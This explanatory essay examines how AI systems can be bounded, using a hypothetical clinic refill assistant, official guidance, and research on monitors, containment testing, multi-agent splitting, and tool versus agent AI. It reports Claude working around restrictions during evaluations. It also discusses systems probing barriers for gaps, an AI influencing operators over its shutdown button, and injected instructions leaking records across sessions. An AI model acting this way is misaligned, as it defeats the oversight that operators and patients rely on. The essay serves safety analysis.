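|---|---|---|
| Actuation-limited | The assistant can't operate the medicine dispenser | Inspect the connections and try to send a command |
| Access-limited | It can't open another patient's record | Request other records from test accounts |
| Tool-use limited | It can call only four listed tools | Propose calls to other tools |
| Knowledge-limited | It can't explain how to make a poison | Ask directly, ask for related facts, and try to retrain the model |

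The first three depend on controls outside the model, while a knowledge limit is a property of the model. Lee and colleagues count a refusal as an external control if a filter produces it. The clinic needs to know which kind of limit it has, because testing the filter doesn't show what the model would answer if the filter failed.

Claims about a system's knowledge are the hardest to support. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base". Few developers could show that a model is unable to deduce something, since it can combine related facts that it retains. A more modest claim would be easier to test, such as that the model does no better than chance on a named set of questions, even after a stated amount of further training. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* measured roughly this.

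Another type of claim, an "envelope" claim, is that a system is safe within tested limits, and also that it stops, reduces its functions or hands over to a person when it detects that it has left them. To support this, the clinic would need evidence about its detector as well as its assistant, including how often the detector misses a patient in distress. Some of this evidence has to come from real use, but at most 10% of the studies in the review linked their claims to monitoring after release.

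### Official guidance

The EU's AI Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Tesla's argument that the driver decides where to use the system would therefore not be enough under such a rule. A business that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. However, stating a purpose doesn't stop anyone from using the system for something else, so the provider still has to decide which limits to build in.

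Singapore launched guidance specifically for AI agents in January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's tools and data, its freedom to choose its own steps, and the damage it can do if it malfunctions, partly by having a way to take it offline. One of IMDA's examples is the drug company MSD, which by default confines agents built into other companies' software to that software, because nobody has tested all the ways they might act across several systems.

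Australia's advice is for a more exposed setting, in which an organisation's agent deals with unknown agents on the open internet. In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the country's industry department. The report describes two ways to operate in this setting. An organisation can "lock down the operating scope", or it can use a general-purpose agent and try to establish trust through shared standards and identity checks. It can also choose not to deploy an agent there.

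Locking down an agent means limiting its tools so that its permitted actions, taken together, can't cause serious harm. Reid and colleagues also recommend narrow goals, fixed procedures, answers based on approved documents, and set formats for anything the agent passes on. They suggest this approach for straightforward tasks, such as helping customers choose from a catalogue or extracting data from claims forms, and accept that it makes the agent far less general. The alternative depends on infrastructure that they describe as largely immature, so locking down looks like the safer choice for most businesses for now.

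### How boundaries widen

A boundary that suits the clinic on the first day may not last. Suppose the clinic makes three changes, each of which solves a real problem. First, it adds a free-text note to refill requests because the pharmacists ask for one. A few months later, the manager lets adult children see an elderly parent's record, and then someone adds web search so the assistant can answer questions about new drugs.

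Default deny works well partly because people notice and complain when a permission is missing. They don't complain about unnecessary permissions, which helps explain why lists of permissions grow. Lists do sometimes shrink, as when Utah removed several medicines from its prescription pilot, but somebody has to look for the problem first.

Few studies seem to have directly measured how quickly agents gain permissions. The closest evidence concerns how people supervise automation as they get used to it. Experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through automatically than new users do. Later versions of one manufacturer's driving system could steer for longer without interruption than earlier ones, and research cited by the NTSB found that drivers did considerably more unrelated things at the wheel when using the later versions. In another study, drivers who were supposed to keep their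 hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. These findings make it plausible that people will also grant an agent more permissions once it has worked well for a while, but they don't show how many or how fast.

There is better evidence that AI is writing more of the tools that agents use. Many agents connect to tools through servers that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Reid and colleagues cite work in which the UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of these servers in early 2025 and in 62% a year later. A clinic that adds a ready-made tool may therefore be adding code that no person has read closely.

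Lee and colleagues also point out that changes such as wider tool access invalidate earlier evidence about an AI system. The clinic's claim that the assistant can't open another patient's record stopped being true when the manager made an exception for families. Web search likewise undermines any claim about what the assistant doesn't know. Lee and colleagues add that an outside company may update the underlying model without telling the organisation that uses it. The clinic would have to repeat the relevant tests after each change.

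IMDA accepts that fixed permissions suit agents poorly, because the access an agent needs can vary with the task and the risk. It advises organisations to grant permissions that expire after a set time or at the end of a session, with a clear procedure for requesting more. An agent shouldn't be able to pass its permissions on, and users generally shouldn't be able to give it more access than they have themselves. Expiry helps because permissions that nobody needs lapse when nobody asks to renew them.

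### Does the system respect its boundary?

The drivers in the Tesla crashes chose to use Autopilot outside its domain, but an agent can leave its domain without anyone choosing that. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The operator may also find it hard to tell that an agent has left its domain. The clinic's gate logs every call it refuses, so staff can count the failed attempts. But if the assistant finds a route around the gate, the gate won't log it, and the clinic would have to learn about it from another record, such as the network's or the pharmacy's.

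### The second line of defence

Yudkowsky prefers directing and limiting a system to opposing it, which implies that a boundary is worth little if the system would cross it whenever it could. Arbital calls a barrier against such a system "a fallback second line of defense", because it matters only once the system is trying to do something its makers don't want.

Arbital applies this to a shutdown button. Making the button work isn't enough, because an AI that objects to being switched off might try to influence the people who can press it. The AI should either want the button to exist and to reflect its operators' decisions, without wanting to affect whether they press it, or not think about the button at all. The makers can still install a lever that cuts the electricity, but they shouldn't count on it.

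Safety engineers have a reply, which Lee and colleagues call a barrier argument: several independent safeguards are less likely to fail together than any one of them is to fail alone. Even Arbital allows that the lever might make things slightly safer. The disagreement is therefore about how much protection a barrier adds, which depends on the second term in this formula:

*P*(crossing) = *P*(the system tries) × *P*(the barrier fails, given that it tries)

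Suppose a system tries to leave its boundary in 3% of tasks and the barrier has a gap in 1% of them. If the attempts are independent of the gaps, the system gets out in 0.03% of tasks. But if the system looks for gaps and tries only when it has found one, every attempt succeeds. In the worst case, it gets out in every task that has a gap, or 1% of tasks, which is 33 times as often.

The barrier argument is therefore strongest for a confused model, because its mistakes are unrelated to the weak points in the clinic's software. It is weaker against an attacker who studies those weak points before planting instructions, and weakest against a very capable system that searches for them itself. In all three cases, a barrier that blocks an attempt can also alert the operators, who can then correct the model before it finds a gap.

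Developers can test the two terms separately. Putting a model in a sandbox with deliberate gaps gives them some idea of how often it will try to leave when it has an opening, but doesn't show how often it would get out in ordinary use. To test the barrier, Reid and colleagues recommend "containment testing", in which security testers take the model's place and try to break out using only what the model could use. If the testers fail, that is good evidence that the barrier has no ordinary mistakes, but a model better at finding security flaws could still break out.

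## Can a system do harm without leaving its boundary?

An AI assistant can do harm inside its boundary by taking a permitted action in the wrong circumstances, by taking steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, by using a tool that does more than its name suggests, or by telling people things that they then act on. If testers can't break out of the sandbox around a clinic's assistant, the assistant probably won't either, but a patient could still get the wrong drug through a request that every rule permits.

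### A valid request for the wrong patient

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril for her blood pressure becomes pregnant. Lisinopril can injure a fetus, so she should stop taking it, but she doesn't know this and asks for a refill. The request meets all of the gate's rules, so it goes through.

The blood thinners on Utah's list pose the same problem. *Bounded Agents*, which proposes a detailed permission system for agents, acknowledges that such a system can't determine "whether a single authorized action is the right one". A person or another program has to check whether a particular refill is right for a particular patient.

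In Utah's prescription pilot, doctors review less of the AI's work as the pilot goes on. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules require a clinician. From January to September 2026, it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. At that rate, the AI and a doctor would disagree on about 30 of every 1,000 renewals, though in some of those cases the AI may be too cautious.

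A reviewer also needs the right information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages of access against how much prescribers usually know when they renew a drug. A narrow knowledge scope can make the system less safe here. Following least privilege, the clinic might show the assistant only the list of prescriptions, but the pregnancy may appear only in a midwife's notes. The clinic could let a separate checker read the whole record and reply only "proceed" or "ask a doctor".

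### Harmless steps that add up

The gate permits a 90-day refill. If an assistant mistakenly requests the same refill ten times in a week, each request is valid, and the patient ends up with 900 days' supply at home. An output constraint that checks one request at a time also passes all ten, so both approaches have this problem.

A limit on the total would prevent it. Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on be the days' supply in each refill of a drug, and *t* the number of days since the first. The gate could require

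*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ − *t* ≤ 100

The left side estimates the patient's remaining supply. A second 90-day refill on the first day would bring it to 180 days, so the gate would block that request, but the patient could reorder from day 80. The gate needs a record of earlier requests to apply this rule.

Totals don't help when the danger lies in a combination of steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads customers' emails, saves them to a file and sends the team a message that includes the raw data. Checking each step separately would probably approve all three.

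One study ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and built a monitor that keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses this record and the type of task to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. The study compared it with simpler monitors on 72 runs, 38 of which ended in a violation.

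| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Running record and type of task | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The last row may be weak evidence of the running record's value. Communication tasks ended in a violation every time and data-handling tasks 80% of the time, compared with 3% or 4% for the other two types. If the 72 test runs had the same mix, a monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without watching the agent, would catch 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs, which are exactly the percentages in the table. The definition of a violation also depended on which tools and files the agent used, so an email with a properly anonymised summary could count as a leak. The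 example of the customer emails is therefore more convincing than the measurements.

*Bounded Agents* forbids certain pairs of actions in the same session, such as reading a confidential document and emailing an outsider. It also caps running totals, including the number of irreversible effects. Its author tested the design by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test did not rely on the model to resist an attack. In all four areas of the AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate of data theft fell to zero, from between 75% and 100%. The agents' task success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

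The guarantee covers only the combinations that someone has listed, so, like any list of harms, it can miss those nobody thought of. It also assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions. If the clinic's assistant keeps notes between conversations, an injected instruction might make it copy a record into its notes on Monday and send them on Tuesday.

### Limits on how long an agent works alone

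A regulator could limit how many actions an agent takes before a person checks on it, instead of listing dangerous combinations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes this mainly to prevent global catastrophes. Developers can leave obviously dangerous actions out of an agent's action space, but thousands or millions of individually acceptable actions could still lead to a dangerous situation. Nobody can list the warning signs of such a situation in advance, so Osogami would regulate the sequence of actions, which the agent can record.

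In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk. Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence to a regulator. If several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to cooperate without a common controller.

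The number of sequences grows too quickly for anyone to test them all. With only four possible actions, there are over a million sequences of ten, before counting different drugs and dates. Testers would have to rely on samples, which could miss rare dangerous sequences. Length is also a crude measure of risk, since an agent can leak a record in two steps or safely read a thousand leaflets. Osogami accepts that length isn't a direct measure of risk and offers the limit as a starting point. The limit makes more sense for a powerful agent that might run unattended for weeks than for the clinic's assistant.

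### Conversations that go wrong gradually

A series of acceptable replies can also do harm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* treats safety as a property of the whole interaction, as engineers do for robots. A robot's controller has to keep the machine out of positions from which a collision becomes unavoidable, even if the next movement is harmless. For a conversation, the set of safe replies would be

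*A*_safe(*s*) = {*a* : *f*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*) ∈ *S*_safe for every *ξ*}

Here *s* is the state of the conversation so far, *a* is a possible reply, and *ξ* covers whatever the system can't control, such as the patient's mood. The function *f* gives the next state, and *S*_safe is the set of acceptable states. A reply is allowed only if the conversation stays acceptable whatever the patient does. Taken literally, this could rule out every reply, because nobody can foresee everything a distressed person might do. The researchers therefore rely on approximations and don't offer a formal guarantee.

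The researchers give an example in which a user writes that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the model suggests getting some rest. The reply is polite and contains nothing forbidden. But simulating the next few turns might show that this reply often leads to the user announcing a decision to die, and the program running the simulation could start a crisis procedure instead. The researchers suggest this kind of lookahead as an extension.

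The system they did build has a second program that monitors features such as tone and length across the conversation and can make the model rewrite a reply. They have used it for small talk, for training autistic adults at home and for calming students in schools. In the small-talk study, models told to chat casually kept drifting back to offering facts and help, and the monitor kept them casual better than instructions did. This is useful evidence about drift, but small talk is a much easier test than a conversation with a suicidal patient.

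### One tool that can do almost anything

A short list of tools can give an AI system a very large action space. With 190 drugs and three lengths of supply, the clinic's assistant can make 570 refill requests for a patient. Suppose the clinic adds a tool that runs code, so the assistant can calculate doses by body weight. If the tool accepts any text of 100 characters, there are more than 10¹⁹⁷ possible inputs. Most are gibberish, but some can read files, delete them or send them over the internet if the computer's permissions allow it.

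The clinic's list has grown by only one entry, "run code", but it no longer shows much of what the assistant can do. A ban on pairs of actions can also fail, because a single script can read a record and send it. *Bounded Agents* notes that its protection depends on how finely the designer sorts tools into types of action. A browser creates a similar problem because it lets the assistant use the functions of every website it can reach, which may include other AI systems.

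Osogami argues that an agent isn't ready for use if its action space is too open-ended for developers to make each action safe. That would rule out most programming agents, which seems too strict when a sandbox can limit what their code reaches. An easier solution for the clinic is to replace the code tool with a dose calculator that accepts a drug and a weight and returns a number.

### Harm through people

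An assistant with no tools can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Osogami mentions lawyers who filed a court document citing cases ChatGPT invented, and a professor who insisted on failing students after ChatGPT falsely claimed to have written their papers. A limit on subject matter might have prevented the professor's mistake, because an operator could exclude questions about who wrote a text. It wouldn't have helped the lawyers, because an AI legal assistant needs to find cases.

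A patient at the clinic might ask whether her heart tablets could be making her dizzy. The assistant correctly says they could, and she stops taking them. The assistant has no permission to change her treatment and makes no tool call, so the gate has nothing to block or log. A check on the answer could help by requiring a warning not to stop the tablets without asking a doctor.

Staff can also do things the assistant can't. If the note on a refill request wrongly says a doctor has doubled the dose, a pharmacist who trusts it may dispense the higher dose. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that people can give a group of AI agents abilities it lacks, such as legal standing, other people's trust or a physical body, perhaps without knowing the wider purpose. The clinic should therefore consider what its staff can do at the assistant's request, and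 have pharmacists confirm any change of dose with the prescriber.

### Splitting abilities among several agents

Some harms require several abilities at once. To leak a patient's record because of a sentence in a referral letter, an agent has to read the letter, have access to the record and be able to send messages. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose dividing such abilities among several limited agents. They describe four kinds of limit:

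| Limit | What it restricts | Example for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the agent can observe or has learned | The agent that reads letters can't open records |
| Architecture | How the agent represents the world and makes choices | The refill agent looks up fixed rules and can't plan |
| Resources | Computing power, memory or time | The booking agent can take ten steps per request |
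| Affordances | Which actions are available | Only the messaging agent can contact anyone outside |

A designer has to choose the right limit for the agent. For example, extra thinking time helps a chess program that calculates ahead but not one that looks up stored positions, so limiting thinking time would hardly affect the second program.

The argument for splitting a system into several agents is that some harms require private data, untrusted text and outside communication together. If no agent has all three, such a harm can happen only if something passes between agents, where software can inspect or block it. For example, the letters agent could pass on only an appointment date, like the quarantined model in CaMeL, and the messaging agent could send only what a checker has approved. Hyland and colleagues also expect narrow agents to be easier to test and their failures easier to trace.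 Their position paper has no experiments, and its diagrams of the agents' abilities are illustrative.

The main objection is that a combined system can do what its parts cannot, which is the reason for building it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of agents in which one finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them with code. Together they produce a financial report that none could produce alone. Agents could divide a harmful task in the same way.

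Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a simple version of this objection. Let cl(*A*) be everything that a system can eventually do if it starts with the abilities in *A*. Suppose that *u*₁ is reading records, *u*₂ is sending messages, and the two together make possible a forbidden result *f*, leaking a record. Then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

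In Spera's example, two agents each pass a safety test alone but fail it as a pair. Spera says the example is deliberately minimal and security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. The practical lesson is to test the whole system. A computer can quickly work out everything a set of abilities makes possible, but only if someone has listed which abilities combine to produce what.

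Hyland and colleagues themselves warn that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole and that abilities may recombine, so this doesn't refute them. Their proposal depends on the checks between agents. Those checks are output constraints, so they miss some violations and reject some acceptable messages, but they can be simpler than a check on a general assistant's answers. Software can easily confirm that a message contains only a date, while confirming that a free-text summary contains nothing private is much harder. A checker that runs on the same model as the agents may also miss the same problems they do.

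Messages that look harmless individually can reveal private information when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes tests in which one agent might hold a table linking customer numbers to names and another a table linking the same numbers to products. Neither table shows what a named person bought, but anyone who gets answers from both agents can work it out. In a clinic, the products could be HIV drugs. To prevent this, a check on each agent's messages would have to account for what the other agents had already disclosed.

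One partial solution is to apply a common set of limits to all the agents in a task. In *Bounded Agents*, an agent that receives work from another gets only the permissions that both its own role and the other agent's permissions allow, while the bans on combinations accumulate. If *R* is the set of resources an agent may use, *A* its permitted types of action, *D* the classes of data it may handle and *X* the forbidden combinations, then

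(*R*₁, *A*₁, *D*₁, *X*₁) ⊓ (*R*₂, *A*₂, *D*₂, *X*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The software also keeps one history for the whole session. Once one agent has read a confidential record, another agent can't email an outsider if that combination is on the list.

The agent that coordinates the others is another weak point. If it can see all the information and use every tool, the clinic has rebuilt the single powerful agent it was trying to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators a narrow job, having several check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. They accept that some work, such as open-ended research, may be hard to divide.

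The clinic can't put checks between its own agents and other companies' systems. Anyone who copies an answer from the clinic's assistant into another company's chatbot moves it beyond every limit the clinic has set. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people could combine models themselves by splitting a harmful task into parts and giving each part to the model best suited to it.

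## What does limiting scope cost, and who would accept it?

Most of the limits that researchers have tested make a system less useful. A medical assistant lost at least 9% of its correct results under domain certification, and agents using CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as undefended ones. A clinic that uses such an assistant can decide whether its risks justify a loss like that. The company that makes the underlying model has more to lose, because it sells the same model to law firms, programmers and other customers. Since at least 2012, people who worry about advanced AI have argued over whether anyone would settle for a limited system when they could have a general one.

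### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, suggested that an AGI could work like Google Maps. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was reviewing the organisation that later became MIRI. The institute expected an AGI to pursue a goal and reshape the world to achieve it. Google Maps only scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool and described its program in two steps:

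1. Calculate which action *A* would do most to increase some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*.
2. Show the user *A*, its likely consequences and the alternatives.

An agent takes the same first step but then carries out *A*. If the clinic's assistant were a tool, it would work out which refill a patient needs and display it, and a pharmacist would place the order. Tool AI is therefore an extreme limit on what a system may do, without any limit on what it may know.

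Karnofsky thought a tool AGI could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent, because nothing in the second step gives it a reason to deceive anyone. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could also use it to test the goals they planned to give a later agent.

He expected the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to the institute, but in giving it he concedes that tool AI would need enforcement.

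Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argued that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, partly because having the tool explain its plans to people has hidden dangers. For example, a tool might report that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. People may be unable to check this, so the designers make the system present its plans in an understandable way. It then has to predict how people will react to an explanation, and if it scores explanations by their results, it may select a false one that leads to a good outcome.

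Yudkowsky also doubted that tools are the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without asking permission, because in most cases human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little. These examples show that people dislike approving every action. However, a fuel controller can do very little besides control fuel, so the examples support the case for narrow agents at least as well as the case for general ones.

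### The pull towards agents

The most detailed case against tool AI is by the writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of it is economic. If a person takes a share *h* of the time a process needs, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, then the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The overall speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is the share of the original time taken by the human. Suppose a refill takes ten minutes, nine of which are the pharmacist's. An assistant that does the other minute of work ten times faster reduces the total only to 9.1 minutes. The clinic would save far more time by removing the pharmacist, and the temptation to do so grows as the AI improves.

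The person may eventually make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of chess programs. At first strong human players chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. But chess has a clear winner and the program has the full position, whereas a pharmacist may know something about the patient that is not in the record.

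Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by not acting, so with enough experience it should perform at least as well. But this argument treats every choice as an action, from focusing on one part of an image to running an experiment. A designer can let a system decide how long to think without letting it send email. The argument therefore supports giving a system freedom in its computation more strongly than it supports giving it more tools.

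Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them. The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool may itself recommend using an agent instead. If the clinic asks for the most efficient way to handle refills, the best plan may be to let the AI handle them.

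By 2016 Karnofsky was less confident in the idea. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. It is also hard to see how a system trained this way reaches its answers, and Karnofsky had been counting on tools to show their reasoning. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

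### Services that finish

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a limit that allows agents. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services that perform tasks for people. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Its opposite is an AGI agent that pursues an open-ended goal for as long as it exists. "Translate this leaflet into Polish within a minute" is a bounded task, because the system delivers the leaflet and stops. "Keep our patients as healthy as possible" has no end point, and more money or influence would always help the system pursue it.

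Under this proposal, the collection of services has general ability as a whole, and it can include services that develop new services. In the 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that agents would be useful products but not central. This partly answers Gwern, because a bounded agent can act quickly without asking permission at every step.

The definition won't have much effect without numerical limits, though, because a task with a billion-dollar budget and a ten-year deadline is also bounded. And a bounded task doesn't require a narrow model. The clinic's assistant would count as a service in Drexler's sense, but its underlying model can still draft a tenancy agreement.

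### A zone between useful and dangerous

A more recent proposal limits the system's abilities as well as its tasks. *Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote in early 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, assumes that nobody will slow AI down much and that nobody will learn in time how to make an arbitrarily powerful system safe. Under those assumptions, the remaining option is to build systems that have limited effects and that people can interrupt.

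Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each ability, such as chemistry, programming or persuasion. A system is a point *c* in this space. Some combinations of abilities are strong enough to provide much of the benefit that people expect from superintelligence. Others are strong enough to cause a catastrophe. The "Goldilocks Zone" lies between these two thresholds, and one way to write it is

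{*c* : benefit(*c*) ≥ *b* and danger(*c*) < *d*}

The conjecture is that systems inside this zone can safely deliver the key benefits of superintelligence. They would have "spiked" abilities, with great skill in some areas and little in others, so people would need different systems for different fields. Mateusz doesn't claim to know that the zone exists. Even if it does, a system might leave it by learning, or because somebody modified the system or gave it new tools.

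Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* describes a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which a system could be arbitrarily powerful within its domain and still be safe. Dovetail compares this to electricity, which could do great damage outside the wires but stays in them. Engineers trust wires because they understand the physics, but nobody yet has a comparable theory for AI.

Mateusz's main example of a bounded system is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It reads the literature, searches through possible molecules, and designs and runs tests on cells or organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown tissue that imitate an organ. For any such system, Mateusz would ask how large its effects can be and whether people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. The laboratory's answers might look like this:

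| | How large can the effects be? | Can people stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | The assistant could damage equipment or make a harmful compound, but it tests only on cells and organoids | A trusted person or a conventional program assesses every experiment before it runs |
| Outside the domain | It lacks the skills to manipulate people or copy itself to other computers | Drugs reach the public only after animal and human trials, which researchers can halt |

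Limits should be stricter outside the domain, because people have less control there. The larger or less certain the possible effects, the more confident people need to be that they can interrupt them. The builders also need to understand the domain well enough to predict what could go wrong. For this reason Mateusz rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, though a bounded system might do parts of it that people can check.

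### Testing the idea on drug research

Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" if the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. Self-driving cars, psychotherapy and medical research are examples. The benefits encourage people to build very capable systems and to be too optimistic about their safety.

Drug research is therefore a hard test, and the laboratory assistant passes only part of it. Mateusz says the assistant must not have a good understanding of human psychology and society, or the computer skills to copy itself or escape. These limits are sensible precautions against losing control of the system, but they don't prevent it from designing a poison.

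A drug search has to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them. Suppose it ranks each molecule *m* by

score(*m*) = benefit(*m*) − *λ* × toxicity(*m*)

The same program finds effective drugs with few side effects when *λ* is positive and poisons when *λ* is large and negative. Removing its knowledge of toxicity would prevent it from finding poisons, but the assistant would then recommend drugs that harm patients. Any knowledge of toxicity good enough to find safe drugs is also good enough to find poisons.

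The conjecture might survive this objection, because Mateusz is mainly concerned with a catastrophe in which people can't stop an AI. By that standard, the assistant could be inside the zone and still be dangerous if someone misused it. Protection against misuse then depends on who can use the assistant, which materials it can obtain and who assesses each experiment, the last of which is an output constraint.

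The two forbidden abilities are also hard to separate from the work. Research on antidepressants requires some knowledge of psychology, and an assistant that corrects faults in automated experiments may need to program the machines. One of Mateusz's other safety measures, favouring molecules that resemble drugs already tested, would make the search less likely to find an entirely new kind of drug.

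Mateusz thought the technical problem was probably solvable, partly because AI abilities were so uneven in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, and language models had not yet done anything very important. Mateusz warned that this unevenness might disappear, in which case developers would have to create it deliberately. The experiments on filtering training data show that they can do this in small models, at least for some kinds of knowledge.

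### Removing goals, or outlawing a combination

Two other proposals from early 2025 identify three properties that make AI dangerous in combination and try to prevent any system from having all three. One relies on a new design and the other mostly on law.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists the three properties as intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions available to a system. The paper's "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the actions to reporting a probability.

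It would have two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the data and weighs each by how well it fits and how simple it is. The second answers questions by averaging over the theories. For a question *X*, an answer *Y*, data *D* and theories *θ*, the calculation is

*P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *θ*) × *P*(*θ* | *D*)

where the sum covers every theory. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a drug equally well. One predicts a 40% chance of harm to a certain patient and the other 2%. A Scientist AI would report 21%, while an ordinary neural network might settle on the second theory and report 2%. Because each question has only one correct probability, the system has no room to choose an answer for the effect it would have on people.

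Bengio and colleagues would use their design to help scientists, to support research on safer AI, and to check the actions that agents propose. In the last role it would be an output constraint. They admit that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software do it. Someone could also ask it to help design a biological weapon. They would have a second copy screen questions and answers, and they say laws are necessary too. The design was more a research plan than a product, and researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories short enough for a small network to generate.

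Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow most systems and restrict those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions is general but passive. Both would be legal. Aguirre would discourage the full combination in several ways:

- **Liability.** Developers would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers who showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only the ordinary rules.
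- **Licences.** A regulator would demand stronger evidence of safety for more capable systems.
- **Limits on computing.** No model could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, or run at more than 10²⁰ a second.

| | Scientist AI | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No limit | May be broad if the system is weak or passive |
| Actions | Reports probabilities only | May be broad if the system is weak or narrow |
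| Goals | None | Allowed |
| Means of enforcement | The system's design, with screening of questions and answers | Liability, licences and limits on computing |

A system that is narrow and passive under Aguirre's categories could still be an expert in a high-risk domain, such as viruses. Aguirre notices this and would regulate such a system more strictly. A very capable general system may also be easy to make autonomous, a problem Bengio and colleagues found with their own design.

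The limits on computing would weaken with time, so regulators would have to keep lowering them. Aguirre cites evidence that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what had taken nearly 16 times as many three years earlier.

### Can narrow systems compete?

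Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. The best evidence is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It has helped biologists a great deal, and according to Aguirre it took only about one hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Biologists can also use it to check part of an answer like the one in Yudkowsky's cancer example, by predicting whether the protein would fold as described.

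AlphaFold had a well-defined problem, though, and many known protein structures to learn from. Aguirre acknowledges that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive safely, even though driving looks like a narrow task. The car has to recognise that a child may follow a ball into the road. The clinic's assistant also needs broad knowledge, because patients mention their jobs, families and holidays when they ask about medicines.

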